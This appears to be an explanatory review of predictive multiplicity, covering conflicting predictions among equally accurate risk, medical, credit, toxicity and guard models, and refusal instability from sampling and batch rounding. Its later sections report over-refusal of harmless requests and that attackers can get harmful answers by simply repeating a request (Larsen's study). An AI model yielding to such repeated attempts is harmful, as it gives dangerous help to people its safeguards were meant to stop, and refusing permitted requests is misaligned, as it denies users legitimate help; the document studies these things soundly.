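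With a tolerance of one percentage point, this produced 78 models. The solver ran out of time before proving that any of them was the best possible, so the tolerance is relative to the best model it found.

Two models picked at random from the 78 agreed on 91% of predictions for the 2019 releases. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people, and most of the conflicting predictions were close to the decision boundary. The models still differed widely in the points they gave to each feature.

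Singh and Castillo also proved how low the agreement could have been. If r of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models conflict on that person. For a given number of errors, the total is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over people. This gives

average agreement ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − f(1 − f)] / [K(K − 1)/2],

where μ is K times the models' average error rate and f is the fractional part of μ. The scoring systems from the first stage were wrong on 35.4% of the test cases. For 78 models with that error rate, the formula guarantees only about 54% agreement. The observed 91% is much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people.

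Singh and Castillo conclude that many good models can exist without severe predictive multiplicity. The evidence supports this for the typical pair of models. However, the contrast with the COMPAS results is smaller than it appears.

| | Marx and colleagues, COMPAS data | Singh and Castillo, Catalan data |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | All linear classifiers within one point of the best | 78 scoring systems within one point of the best found |
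| Extra requirements | None | Signs of risk never lower the score; similar error rates across groups |
| People with at least one conflict | 44% | About 30% |
| Conflict between two models | 17%, the largest from the reference model | 9%, the average over all pairs |

The 44% comes from a separate worst-case search for each person. In one COMPAS example, the reference model predicted that a person would be rearrested. The search found another model that predicted the opposite for this person but agreed with the reference model about practically everyone else and had the same error rates to one decimal place. Random retraining would be unlikely to find such a model. The Catalan search optimised accuracy and fairness and did not look for models that reverse a particular inmate's prediction, so the true share of inmates whose prediction would change under some good model could be well above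 30%. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this and leave the person-by-person search to future work.

They suggest that the extra requirements may have kept conflict low by ruling out some models. But *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) shows that adding a fairness constraint can increase multiplicity. The constraint may rule out a single best model and leave several others tied for best. In the Catalan search, the fairness stage kept the original limit on error, so it could only remove models from the set, but the average conflict among the remaining models could still have risen or fallen. A fairness criterion also does not always narrow the set to one model. When Marx and colleagues used equal accuracy across ethnic groups to break ties on the COMPAS data, 102 models remained.

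For the contested cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, arguing that doubt should favour the person facing punishment. Compared with the average first-stage model, this policy cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders it missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. For every 1,000 people released, that is about 108 fewer people wrongly labelled as reoffenders and 41 more missed reoffenders.

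Overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 71.2%, though some of this gain may have little to do with multiplicity. About 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test data, partly because the researchers could not yet confirm which of the more recently released people had stayed out of prison. Models trained on such data are likely to overpredict reoffending, so almost any policy that lowers scores would have an advantage in accuracy.

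### Differences between ethnic groups

The choice of model can affect some groups more than others. In the COMPAS data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found that the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. Watson-Daniels and colleagues studied rearrest risk scores and found a different order. A competing model could move the score by at least 20 points for 39% of African Americans, 49% of white people and 98% of Hispanic people. The two studies predicted different outcomes and counted conflicts differently, so they do not contradict each other, but they also do not support a general ranking of which groups are most affected.

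The very high figure for Hispanic people would fit the experiment with a small group and a large one, although the study did not establish the cause. Measurements are also less certain for small groups. Women account for only 655 of the 17,542 Catalan releases, so the test data would include about 70 women if their share were the same. If 30% of women in general had contested predictions, the share in a sample of 70 could easily be anywhere from 19% to 41%. For the whole test group of 1,881, the range would be only about 28% to 32%. Singh and Castillo found agreement above the guaranteed minimum in every group, but they advise caution about the smaller ones for this reason. An exact search does not remove this uncertainty, because its result is exact only for the people in the dataset.

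### Medical and credit scores

Medical models that are equally accurate by one measure can still classify the same patient differently. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained five types of model on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, 19% of whom had one. Three of the models had the same AUC, 0.84, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a clot a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one. These three models estimated one patient's risk at 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%. The study used a threshold of 2%, so only the third would have classified the patient as having a clot.

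At that threshold, one of the three models flagged every patient and another flagged about 36%, so the two disagreed on roughly 64% of patients. The model that flagged fewer patients also missed 18% of the clots, a serious failing when the threshold is set low to avoid missing them. The models ranked patients about equally well but were not equally good at deciding whom to flag. If performance means the quality of that decision, much of their disagreement falls outside predictive multiplicity.

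Near-ties between models are also common in lending. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) reports the Rashomon ratio, the share of candidate models that perform about as well as the best, for each of nine public credit datasets. The ratio ranged from 0.45 to 1, and it was 1 even for a dataset with more than 250,000 records. This shows that lenders would often have many good models to choose from, but the ratio does not measure how many applicants would get a different decision depending on the model.

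Credit data also tend to contain far fewer defaults than repayments. Developers often correct for this by duplicating the rarer cases or removing some of the common ones. *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity* (Cavus and Biecek, 2024) cites earlier evidence that such balancing can increase multiplicity. Marx and colleagues duplicated the rarer cases in their recidivism data and found that this made almost no difference to their measures. A lender would have to check the effect on its own data.

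### Whether a conflict makes a decision unreliable

When good models conflict on a decision, its reliability depends on how they split. If half of them predict that a person will reoffend and half predict the opposite, exactly half are right whatever the person does, so picking one at random is no better than flipping a coin. But if only one model out of 78 dissents, the prediction of the other 77 may still be very reliable. On the contested 30% of Catalan cases, the average conflict was equivalent to about 18% of the models dissenting on each case. Many of those predictions are therefore doubtful, but not all are as unreliable as a coin flip.

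Worst-case figures are weaker evidence of unreliability. If a model is flexible enough to make an exception for one person with a unique record, reversing that person's prediction adds at most one error, or about 0.02 percentage points with the roughly 4,300 people in the COMPAS training data. With models this flexible, every person with a unique record would count as ambiguous, including those whose cases are clear. Linear classifiers cannot make exceptions so freely, which helps keep the COMPAS figure down to 44%. That figure is the share of people whose case a similarly accurate model would decide differently, so it does not measure how many people received an unreliable prediction.

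Using data on sleep apnoea, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that at least one competing model could change the risk estimate by 20 points or more for 95.8% of patients, but no single competing model did so for more than 1.2% of them.

Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, defend a more careful version of the inference. They argue that conflicts between good models reveal uncertainty about which model is right, and that more data or a better type of model could reduce this uncertainty. Errors that all the good models share would then come from noise in the outcome. The argument depends on the models being complex enough to capture the real pattern. If they are all too simple, they may all miss it and make the same avoidable mistake.

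Agreement between models also doesn't guarantee that their predictions are reliable. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five models to predict deaths among 4,377 covid-19 patients in Brazilian hospitals. The models' AUCs were all 0.85 or 0.86. All five were right about 66.5% of the test patients and all five were wrong about 11.5%, so when they agreed, they were wrong about roughly one in seven patients. The patients whom every model got wrong differed from those whom every model got right in age, breathing rate and several blood measurements. Comparing the models' predictions would not have identified the patients whom every model got wrong, because the models agreed about them.

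## Content moderation decisions that depend on the random seed

Risk scores usually use a few dozen recorded facts about a person, while moderation models have to process free text, and platforms rely on them for far more decisions. According to *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disagreement among Reddit moderators, Meta reports that AI tools, rather than users, detect about 95% of the hate speech it removes from Facebook and Instagram. A 2024 experiment by Gomez and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that such decisions can depend on a training seed.

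### Forty copies of one classifier

The researchers first looked for a model that a company might use. On 1 January 2024, eight English-language toxicity classifiers on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had more than 3,000 downloads. The researchers chose the most accurate of the eight, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, as their reference model.

ToxiGen-RoBERTa's developers made it by fine-tuning: they took a language model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further on labelled examples of toxic and harmless statements. Gomez and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning. They ran 60 trial trainings to find good settings, then used those settings to train 40 copies on the same 4,601 examples, each with a different seed. On ToxiGen's test data, the 40 copies were between 83.4% and 86.8% accurate, compared with 83.4% for the reference model. The researchers discarded five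 copies whose training error exceeded the tolerance and kept 35.

They ran these copies on test texts from four public datasets. ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written statements that imply contempt without using slurs. Social Bias Frames also contains mostly implicit toxicity. People wrote the DynaHate texts to fool classifiers. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network.

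The researchers then repeated the procedure with a second classifier. They fine-tuned 20 copies of it on 100,000 online comments from the Jigsaw collection and kept 16.

| Test texts | ToxiGen family: reference accuracy | Arbitrariness rate | Pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw family: reference accuracy | Arbitrariness rate | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 28.6% | 6.8% | 66.9% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
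| DynaHate | 58.1% | 34.1% | 8.4% | 56.9% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 34.4% | 8.7% | 62.4% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 67.8% | 31.9% | 8.4% | 65.9% | 26.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | | 34.2% | 8.3% | | 23.9% | 6.9% |

### How 34.2% and 8.3% can both be true

In the ToxiGen family, at least two of the 35 copies disagreed on 34.2% of the texts, but two copies picked at random disagreed on only 8.3%. A platform that replaced one copy with another would change about 83 labels in every 1,000. About 342 of those 1,000 labels would depend on which of the 35 copies it used.

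The conflicts were also concentrated in certain texts. If every text were equally likely to divide the copies, a pairwise disagreement of 8.3% would put the arbitrariness rate for 35 copies at about 79%. The actual rate was about one third.

Within the contested third, two random copies conflicted about 24% of the time (8.3% divided by 34.2%). A split of 5 copies against 30 produces roughly that figure, which is why Gomez and colleagues describe the typical conflict as 14% of the models against 86%. Real splits vary from text to text, and the minority could average anywhere from 14% to 21%. The researchers' comparison with a judge flipping a coin needs qualifying, because on most of these texts the coin would be heavily weighted towards one side.

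The Jigsaw family's lower arbitrariness rate comes partly from comparing 16 copies instead of 35. The families are closer on pairwise disagreement, at 6.9% and 8.3%.

The choice of tolerance also made little difference in the ToxiGen family. When the researchers included all 40 copies again, the arbitrariness rate rose by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of the four datasets.

### Whether weak models explain the result

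Outside ToxiGen, the first reference model was right on only 58% to 68% of texts. About 44% of the texts in DynaHate are toxic, so a filter that allowed everything would be right about 56% of the time, nearly as often as the reference model. No platform would knowingly deploy a filter that did this badly on its own posts. Two models that are each wrong on 41.9% of texts can disagree on up to 83.8% of them.

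The copies disagreed much less than their error rates allowed. They conflicted on 8.4% of the DynaHate texts, so if they were about as accurate as the reference model, any two of them shared roughly nine tenths of their errors. A platform would therefore have mislabelled mostly the same texts whichever copy it deployed. Low accuracy probably contributed to the conflict, but it cannot account for all of it. The second reference model was least accurate on DynaHate, but its copies conflicted most on HateXplain. On ToxiGen, the first family averaged 85% accuracy, yet 28.6% of texts received conflicting labels.

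The results on the other three datasets have a more serious problem, because Gomez and colleagues selected the copies by their performance on the data used for fine-tuning. Copies that perform equally well on that data may differ in accuracy elsewhere, much as D'Amour's team found with its stress tests, so some of the conflicts on DynaHate or HateXplain may come from copies that are less accurate on those texts. The ToxiGen figures of 28.6% and 6.8% are the safest to cite for predictive multiplicity in the strict sense.

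These figures probably overstate how often the copies conflict on ordinary posts, because researchers built most of the test sets to be difficult. When Gomez and colleagues ran all 20 Jigsaw copies on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the arbitrariness rate was only 4.7%. That rate is too low for new posts, because the Jigsaw copies had been trained on those comments. The 40 ToxiGen copies, which had not been trained on them, conflicted on 26.5%.

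### Differences between targeted groups

The ToxiGen copies gave conflicting results on about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements and about 30% of misogynistic or misandrist ones. The differences between groups were larger in the Jigsaw family, where racist statements had more than twice the arbitrariness rate of misogynistic or misandrist ones. Gomez and colleagues regard any such difference as discrimination under international human rights law. The results are grouped by whom the texts target, so they do not show whose posts a platform would remove.

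The gaps could also come from how people write about each group. If the anti-LGBTQ statements in these datasets are less explicit than the misogynistic ones, they would be harder to classify whatever group they named. Wang and Song (2026) separate the two explanations in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They selected 421 templates that appear with each of seven groups in HateCheck, a set of short test sentences. Only the group's name changes, so a different label for the same template must come from the group.

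A September 2026 test of four language models compared their responses to the same HateCheck statements about different groups. Many of the apparent group differences in false alarms shrank under this control, partly because HateCheck includes harmless uses of reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and the models often flagged them. Differences in missed hate speech did not disappear. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 Preview treated a sentence expressing disgust at "women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

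These differences are within single models, so they do not show whether the seed affects some groups more than others. Running the same templates through copies retrained with different seeds would show this. Until someone does that, the group differences in Gomez and colleagues' data could be due to the texts, the groups or both.

### Conflicts on texts that humans find clear

Gomez and colleagues tested whether retrained copies of a model disagree only on texts that people also disagree about. They used two datasets with labels from several annotators, the Wikipedia comments and Measuring Hate Speech. They counted a text as clear if every annotator gave it the same label and as unclear otherwise.

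The copies disagreed more on texts that annotators disagreed about, even though their training included no information about those disagreements. This suggests that some texts are hard for people and models alike. But the copies could also disagree substantially on texts that annotators agreed about, so retraining added new conflicts.

A unanimous label is good evidence that a Wikipedia comment is easy, because between 8 and 46 people labelled each one. It is weaker evidence in Measuring Hate Speech, where the number of annotators per comment ranged from 1 to 815 and the researchers' definition counts a comment with a single annotator as "clear". A second annotator might have disputed some of those comments.

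The panels also differ in size, with 35 models but as few as one annotator, so a fair test of whether models are less consistent than people would compare the rate at which two models disagree to the rate at which two annotators disagree.

### Commercial services with different thresholds

Many platforms buy moderation instead of training their own classifier. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 on datasets that were half toxic and half harmless. On ToxiGen, Google's text moderation service was 62.7% accurate and Perspective, made by the Google unit Jigsaw, was 61.6% accurate. But Google's service flagged 39.1% of the harmless texts and missed 35.5% of the toxic ones, while Perspective flagged 1.2% and missed 75.4%. The two services therefore gave different labels to at least about 39% of the texts.

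Most of this disagreement reflects the services' different thresholds for flagging text, although judged by accuracy alone it would count as severe predictive multiplicity. Google's service flagged about 52% of the texts and Perspective about 13%. Perspective was also much better at ranking toxic texts above harmless ones, with an AUC of 82.9% against 65.0%. With a lower threshold, Perspective would probably have been clearly more accurate than Google's service instead of tied with it.

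The direction of the conflicts can help to identify a threshold difference. If two moderators rank texts in the same order and differ only in their thresholds, the stricter one flags everything that the more lenient one flags, plus some more. All the conflicts then run one way. Two recent checks of guard models give enough detail to apply this test:

- In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge model based on DeepSeek agreed on 361 of 400 answers. Llama Guard alone called 26 of the remaining answers unsafe, and the DeepSeek judge alone called 13 unsafe. The paper puts some of the disagreement down to the DeepSeek judge's higher threshold, but that cannot explain the 13 conflicts in the other direction.
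- In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 186 of 200 answers, with seven conflicts each way. A threshold difference would not produce such an even split. Some of the conflicts may have arisen because WildGuard was judging whether an answer was a refusal and Llama Guard whether it was safe.

Thresholds also help explain why language models can agree poorly with human labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) used Claude Haiku to label about 1.25 million comments from news sites, and the model flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. Its agreement with the human labels was low (kappa 0.25). The reported error rates imply that only about 7.6% of the comments were toxic according to the human labels, so the model flagged almost three times as many.

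Comparing moderation systems by their scores can be misleading, because the scores do not mean the same thing in each system and the cut-offs differ. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 with Mistral's. But OpenAI's service appeared to flag texts that scored above about 0.40, and Mistral's appeared to flag those above about 0.63.

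Some of the differences reflect different rules. Mistral's service scored positive statements about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.02. Whether a platform should remove such statements depends on its safety policy, so a more accurate classifier would not resolve this disagreement.

### Guard models and benchmarks with different policies

Guard models have the same problem. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) points out that guard models and the datasets used to test them often follow different safety policies, so "unsafe" does not always mean the same thing. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "controversial", for content whose status depends on the context or the policy. Developers can treat this content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

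Changing only how the largest Qwen3Guard model treats controversial prompts had a large effect on its test results. The report gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged items that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the model flags. On the Aegis benchmark, the model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the ToxicChat benchmark, loose mode scored higher, at 82.8 compared with 68.9 in strict mode. The two benchmarks evidently put the boundary between safe and unsafe in different places, so a single score cannot establish which mode is better.

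The training data can also move the boundary between safe and unsafe. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made a model more permissive and changed some borderline labels from unsafe to safe. They used this effect to find controversial content by training one strict model and one loose model, having both label data that neither had seen in training, and marking the items on which the two models disagreed as controversial.

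Two guard models can have similar average scores over several benchmarks but differ on individual ones, so a developer who sees only the averages might think the choice between them hardly matters. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared a "defensive" and a "permissive" version of the guard model Aegis, whose average F1 scores over four benchmarks were 62.1 and 64.5. The defensive version did better on BeaverTails (66.4 to 63.0), and the permissive one did better on WildGuardMix (67.6 to 59.1).

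Changing the instructions given to one model can also produce a pattern that looks like predictive multiplicity. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) added a dataset's own definition of hate speech, along with descriptions of the labels, to the instructions. For one small model on DynaHate, this changed almost one in five labels but moved the overall score by less than one point. That model was little better than guessing, so its labels may have been unusually easy to change. But labels changed in all six systems for which the researchers counted changes, with the share ranging from 2.8% to 28% depending on the system and dataset. Adding the definition did not reliably improve accuracy.

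Asking one model to take on different political outlooks has a similar effect, even without retraining. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), between 41% and 48% of the items in one text dataset received at least one conflicting label, depending on the model, although the average agreement between two personas was fairly high. This gap resembles the one between 34.2% and 8.3% in Gomez and colleagues' experiment.

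Paraphrasing a text can also change the label a model gives it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that paraphrasing changed fewer than 1% of the labels on texts that six guard models had confidently rated safe. It changed 24% to 83% of labels in the uncertain middle range, and 36% to 75% of those on texts the models had confidently rated unsafe.

### How much the seed matters now

The classifiers in the 2024 experiment were small by present standards, with about 355 million and 124 million parameters. Current language models are far more accurate on some of the same material. In the tests by Paschalides and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had an average F1 score of 0.897 across the two labels on DynaHate. This corresponds to an error rate of roughly 10%, compared with 42% for ToxiGen-RoBERTa.

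Greater accuracy lowers the maximum rate at which two models can conflict, but it doesn't guarantee that the problem has gone away. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of texts can conflict on up to 20%, more than twice the 8.4% that Gomez and colleagues measured on DynaHate.

On HateXplain, which remains difficult, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.776 and a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.677. Luna found 94% of the hateful posts, but about half of the posts it flagged were not hateful according to the dataset. Sol found 78%, and 36% of its flags were wrong. Luna therefore flagged about 1,140 of the 1,924 posts and Sol about 720, so they must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the posts. Sol was clearly more accurate by the dataset's labels, so this is not a disagreement between equally good models.

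The four models tested by Wang and Song come closer to a real tie. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, ranged only from 95.3% to 96.6%, but they made different mistakes. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed almost none of these but mislabelled 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech in order to challenge it. A platform's choice between these models would therefore change which people its moderation mistakes affect.

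All four models also mislabelled the same 26 sentences, whereas independent errors would have produced about three such cases. In 24 of them, the models flagged abuse that was not aimed at a protected group, which falls outside HateCheck's narrower definition of hate speech.

None of these comparisons isolates the seed, because the models come from different companies that used different data and training methods. The seed still matters to developers who fine-tune their own classifiers. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) proposes a training method to reduce the instability the seed causes. The paper also lists sources of variation beyond starting weights and data order, including randomly switching off parts of the network during training and small differences in how hardware calculates.

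Studies of guard models sometimes include retraining, but the published scores can hide disagreements between the retrained versions about individual texts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model trained with three seeds. F1 scores generally varied little between versions, and the paper concludes that performance is consistent.

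*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example in which two copies of a model are both 60% accurate but make the same prediction in only 20% of cases. With two possible labels, that is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, and real copies usually share many more of their errors. The developers of the guard model could get a first estimate of pairwise disagreement among their three versions, without any more training, by comparing the labels they already used to calculate F1. Three versions are too few for a useful arbitrariness rate.

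## Refusals that change when one model is asked again

A chatbot may refuse a request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday without being retrained, because language models choose their words partly at random. Predictive multiplicity in the strict sense requires at least two trained models, so this variation within one model does not qualify, although users meet the same inconsistency either way. A user whom a chatbot refuses, including one who wants help with a crime, may get an answer by asking again, whereas resubmitting a post that a classifier has blocked normally produces the same label.

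### How a model samples a refusal

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token it knows. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

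pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose only two openings are plausible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the model starts to answer about 27% of the time. At 0.7 this falls to 19%, and at 0.3 to about 3%. If the refusal scores six points higher, the model starts to answer only about once in 400 tries even at a temperature of 1. Sampling therefore matters mainly for requests near the boundary between what a model answers and refuses. The opening strongly affects the rest of the reply because each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that starts with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal.

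At temperature zero, the software uses greedy decoding, which means it always takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The sampling seed then has no effect, so in theory the model gives the same reply every time.

### Why replies vary even at temperature zero

In practice they often differ, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010, so the order of the additions changes the total. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

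The order of addition changes mostly because of other users' requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and that the software splits up its sums differently depending on the batch size. The article rejects the common explanation that parallel chips finish their work in an unpredictable order, and reports that the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result each time. The server is consistent given all the requests it is handling, but no user can see or control the other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the small rounding differences then spread through the model's layers until they change a token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the sampling seed does not help, because the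 seed controls only the random draws.

Thinking Machines Lab also asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A refusal would normally be apparent well before that point, so a count of different texts can greatly overstate how often the decision whether to refuse changes.

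### Batch size and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) directly measured how batch conditions affect safety decisions. The first of its four experiments ran three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature zero under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of labels on capability tests such as general knowledge questions.

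This suggests that batching disturbs refusals more than other behaviour, but further checks weakened this finding. Kadadekar checked 63 of the apparent changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real, because the scorer had often mistaken a reworded refusal for a different decision. The corrected safety rate is about 0.16%, or one case in 600, which is close to the uncorrected capability rate (the paper gives no corrected one). Only one person did the checking. In a second experiment with 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and more changes were towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81). The rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. It was highest in models whose wording also changed most between batches, so developers could use changes in wording as a simple warning sign.

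A third experiment varied which other requests were in the same batch. It found no overall effect, though it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 changes, 28 were in the unsafe direction. This imbalance is large, but it rests on few cases and conflicts with the direction found in the 15-model experiment.

The last experiment supports the rounding explanation. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before, and 22 changed again. With software that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, none did. These results all come from small models at temperature zero, and most chatbots are larger and sample at higher temperatures.

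### Larsen's test of 876 harmful requests

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed study of sampling and refusals. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request under 20 settings (four temperatures with five sampling seeds each), for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

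Larsen's stability index for a request is the share of its answers that received the most common label:

stability index = max(refusals, partial answers, compliant answers) / 20.

A request with 14 refusals, four partial answers and two compliant ones scores 14/20, or 0.7. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8. With only two labels, the index would equal one minus the conflict ratio, calculated over repeated answers from one model instead of answers from different models. The flip rate is the share of requests that received more than one label.

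| Model | Flip rate at T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 settings | Unstable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% |

In the headline result, between 18% and 28% of requests changed label, depending on the model. Like the arbitrariness rate, a flip rate tends to rise with the number of attempts. The single-temperature figures use five answers per request, and the pooled figures use 20. The pooled figures also include the effect of changing the temperature, which a user of a chatbot with fixed settings would not experience.

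Many of the changes were also between refusal and partial help. When Larsen labelled responses as refusal, partial help or full compliance, 24.9% of requests changed label on average. The figure fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 17.8% when partial help counted as compliance. All of these requests came from collections of harmful requests.

Instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and classed 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests as unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. The gap is very large, but the exact percentages need caution. They imply 132 unstable requests about copyright, hacking and misinformation alone, more than the study's total for any single model, so they may combine several models. Larsen attributes the gap to the models having no clear line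 on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Another possibility is that these answers are hard to label, since a short or garbled extract from a song could fit any of the three categories.

Random refusals also let attackers get answers by repeating a request. At least one of the 20 answers complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need two attempts for the median combination in this group. But the group includes requests that the models answered nearly every time, so a typical refusal may take more attempts to overcome.

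### How much of the instability comes from the judge

If a judge model labels the same answer differently on two occasions, the flip rate rises even though the tested model's answer has not changed. Larsen measured this "judge noise" using requests for which a model produced identical text five times at temperature zero. The judge gave mixed labels for one of Llama's 643 such requests and nine of Qwen 2.5's 154. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the noise.

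At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero therefore came from the judge. The true number could be much higher. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 flips by itself. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of about 45. These are rough estimates, because requests that always get identical answers may be easier or harder to label than the rest. But they show that a judge that works well on one model's answers may be unreliable on another's. Larsen could not run this check for the other two models.

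A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also labelled the answers from Llama and Qwen 2.5. It agreed with Claude Haiku on 89.1% of them (kappa 0.62). Haiku gave the more compliant label in about four fifths of the disagreements, so much of the difference comes from the judges' different thresholds for compliance. A consistent difference in thresholds would not create flips by itself. More worryingly, the Llama judge labelled 940 answers as refusals that Haiku labelled as full compliance. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The true rate need not lie between these figures, because this filter removes real changes on borderline answers along with the noise, and it keeps mistakes that both judges made.

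Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its labels. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used one small judge model to label 2.46 million answers under three versions of its instructions. The labels matched across all three versions for 75.1% of all answers but only 62.3% of refusals. That judge had a harder task than Larsen's, since it saw the answers without the requests and chose among more categories. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that safety judges contradict one another, and tested whether paraphrasing or translating the material changes each judge's verdict.

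Simpler labels help judges agree. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to sort answers to biology questions into five categories. All three judges disagreed on only 257 of 12,684 answers, and in 256 of those the most common labels were all forms of refusal or non-response. The judges mostly disagreed about the kind of refusal, which would not affect a simple count of refusals.

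### Recent models and harmless borderline requests

Larsen tested small models on harmful requests. Tests of larger, more recent models suggest that refusals of plainly harmful requests can be very consistent. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 requests about dangerous biology that any well-behaved model should refuse, and sent each one five times to 19 models at a temperature of 0.7. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20, refused all 75 times. Four of the seven were Claude models, and all of their refusals came from Anthropic's content filter rather than the model's own reply. Qwen3 Next refused 36 times out of 75, but this total does not show how often its responses to the same request differed.

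Harmless requests that look dangerous are a better place to look for instability. Refusing a request that the safety policy allows is called over-refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent six models 7,063 requests that existing test sets class as harmless or controversial. Whenever a model refused, Jordan sent it the same request four more times in fresh conversations. Two judge models labelled each reply, and Jordan used only requests for which the judges agreed on at least three replies.

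Most refusals were repeated, but a minority were not. Each model replied four more times to the requests it had refused once. The new replies included both refusals and answers for 10.1% of those requests with Claude Opus 5, 1.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 15.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates for three smaller models were between 9% and 11%. These figures leave out requests that a model refused the first time and then answered all four times, although a user would notice that change.

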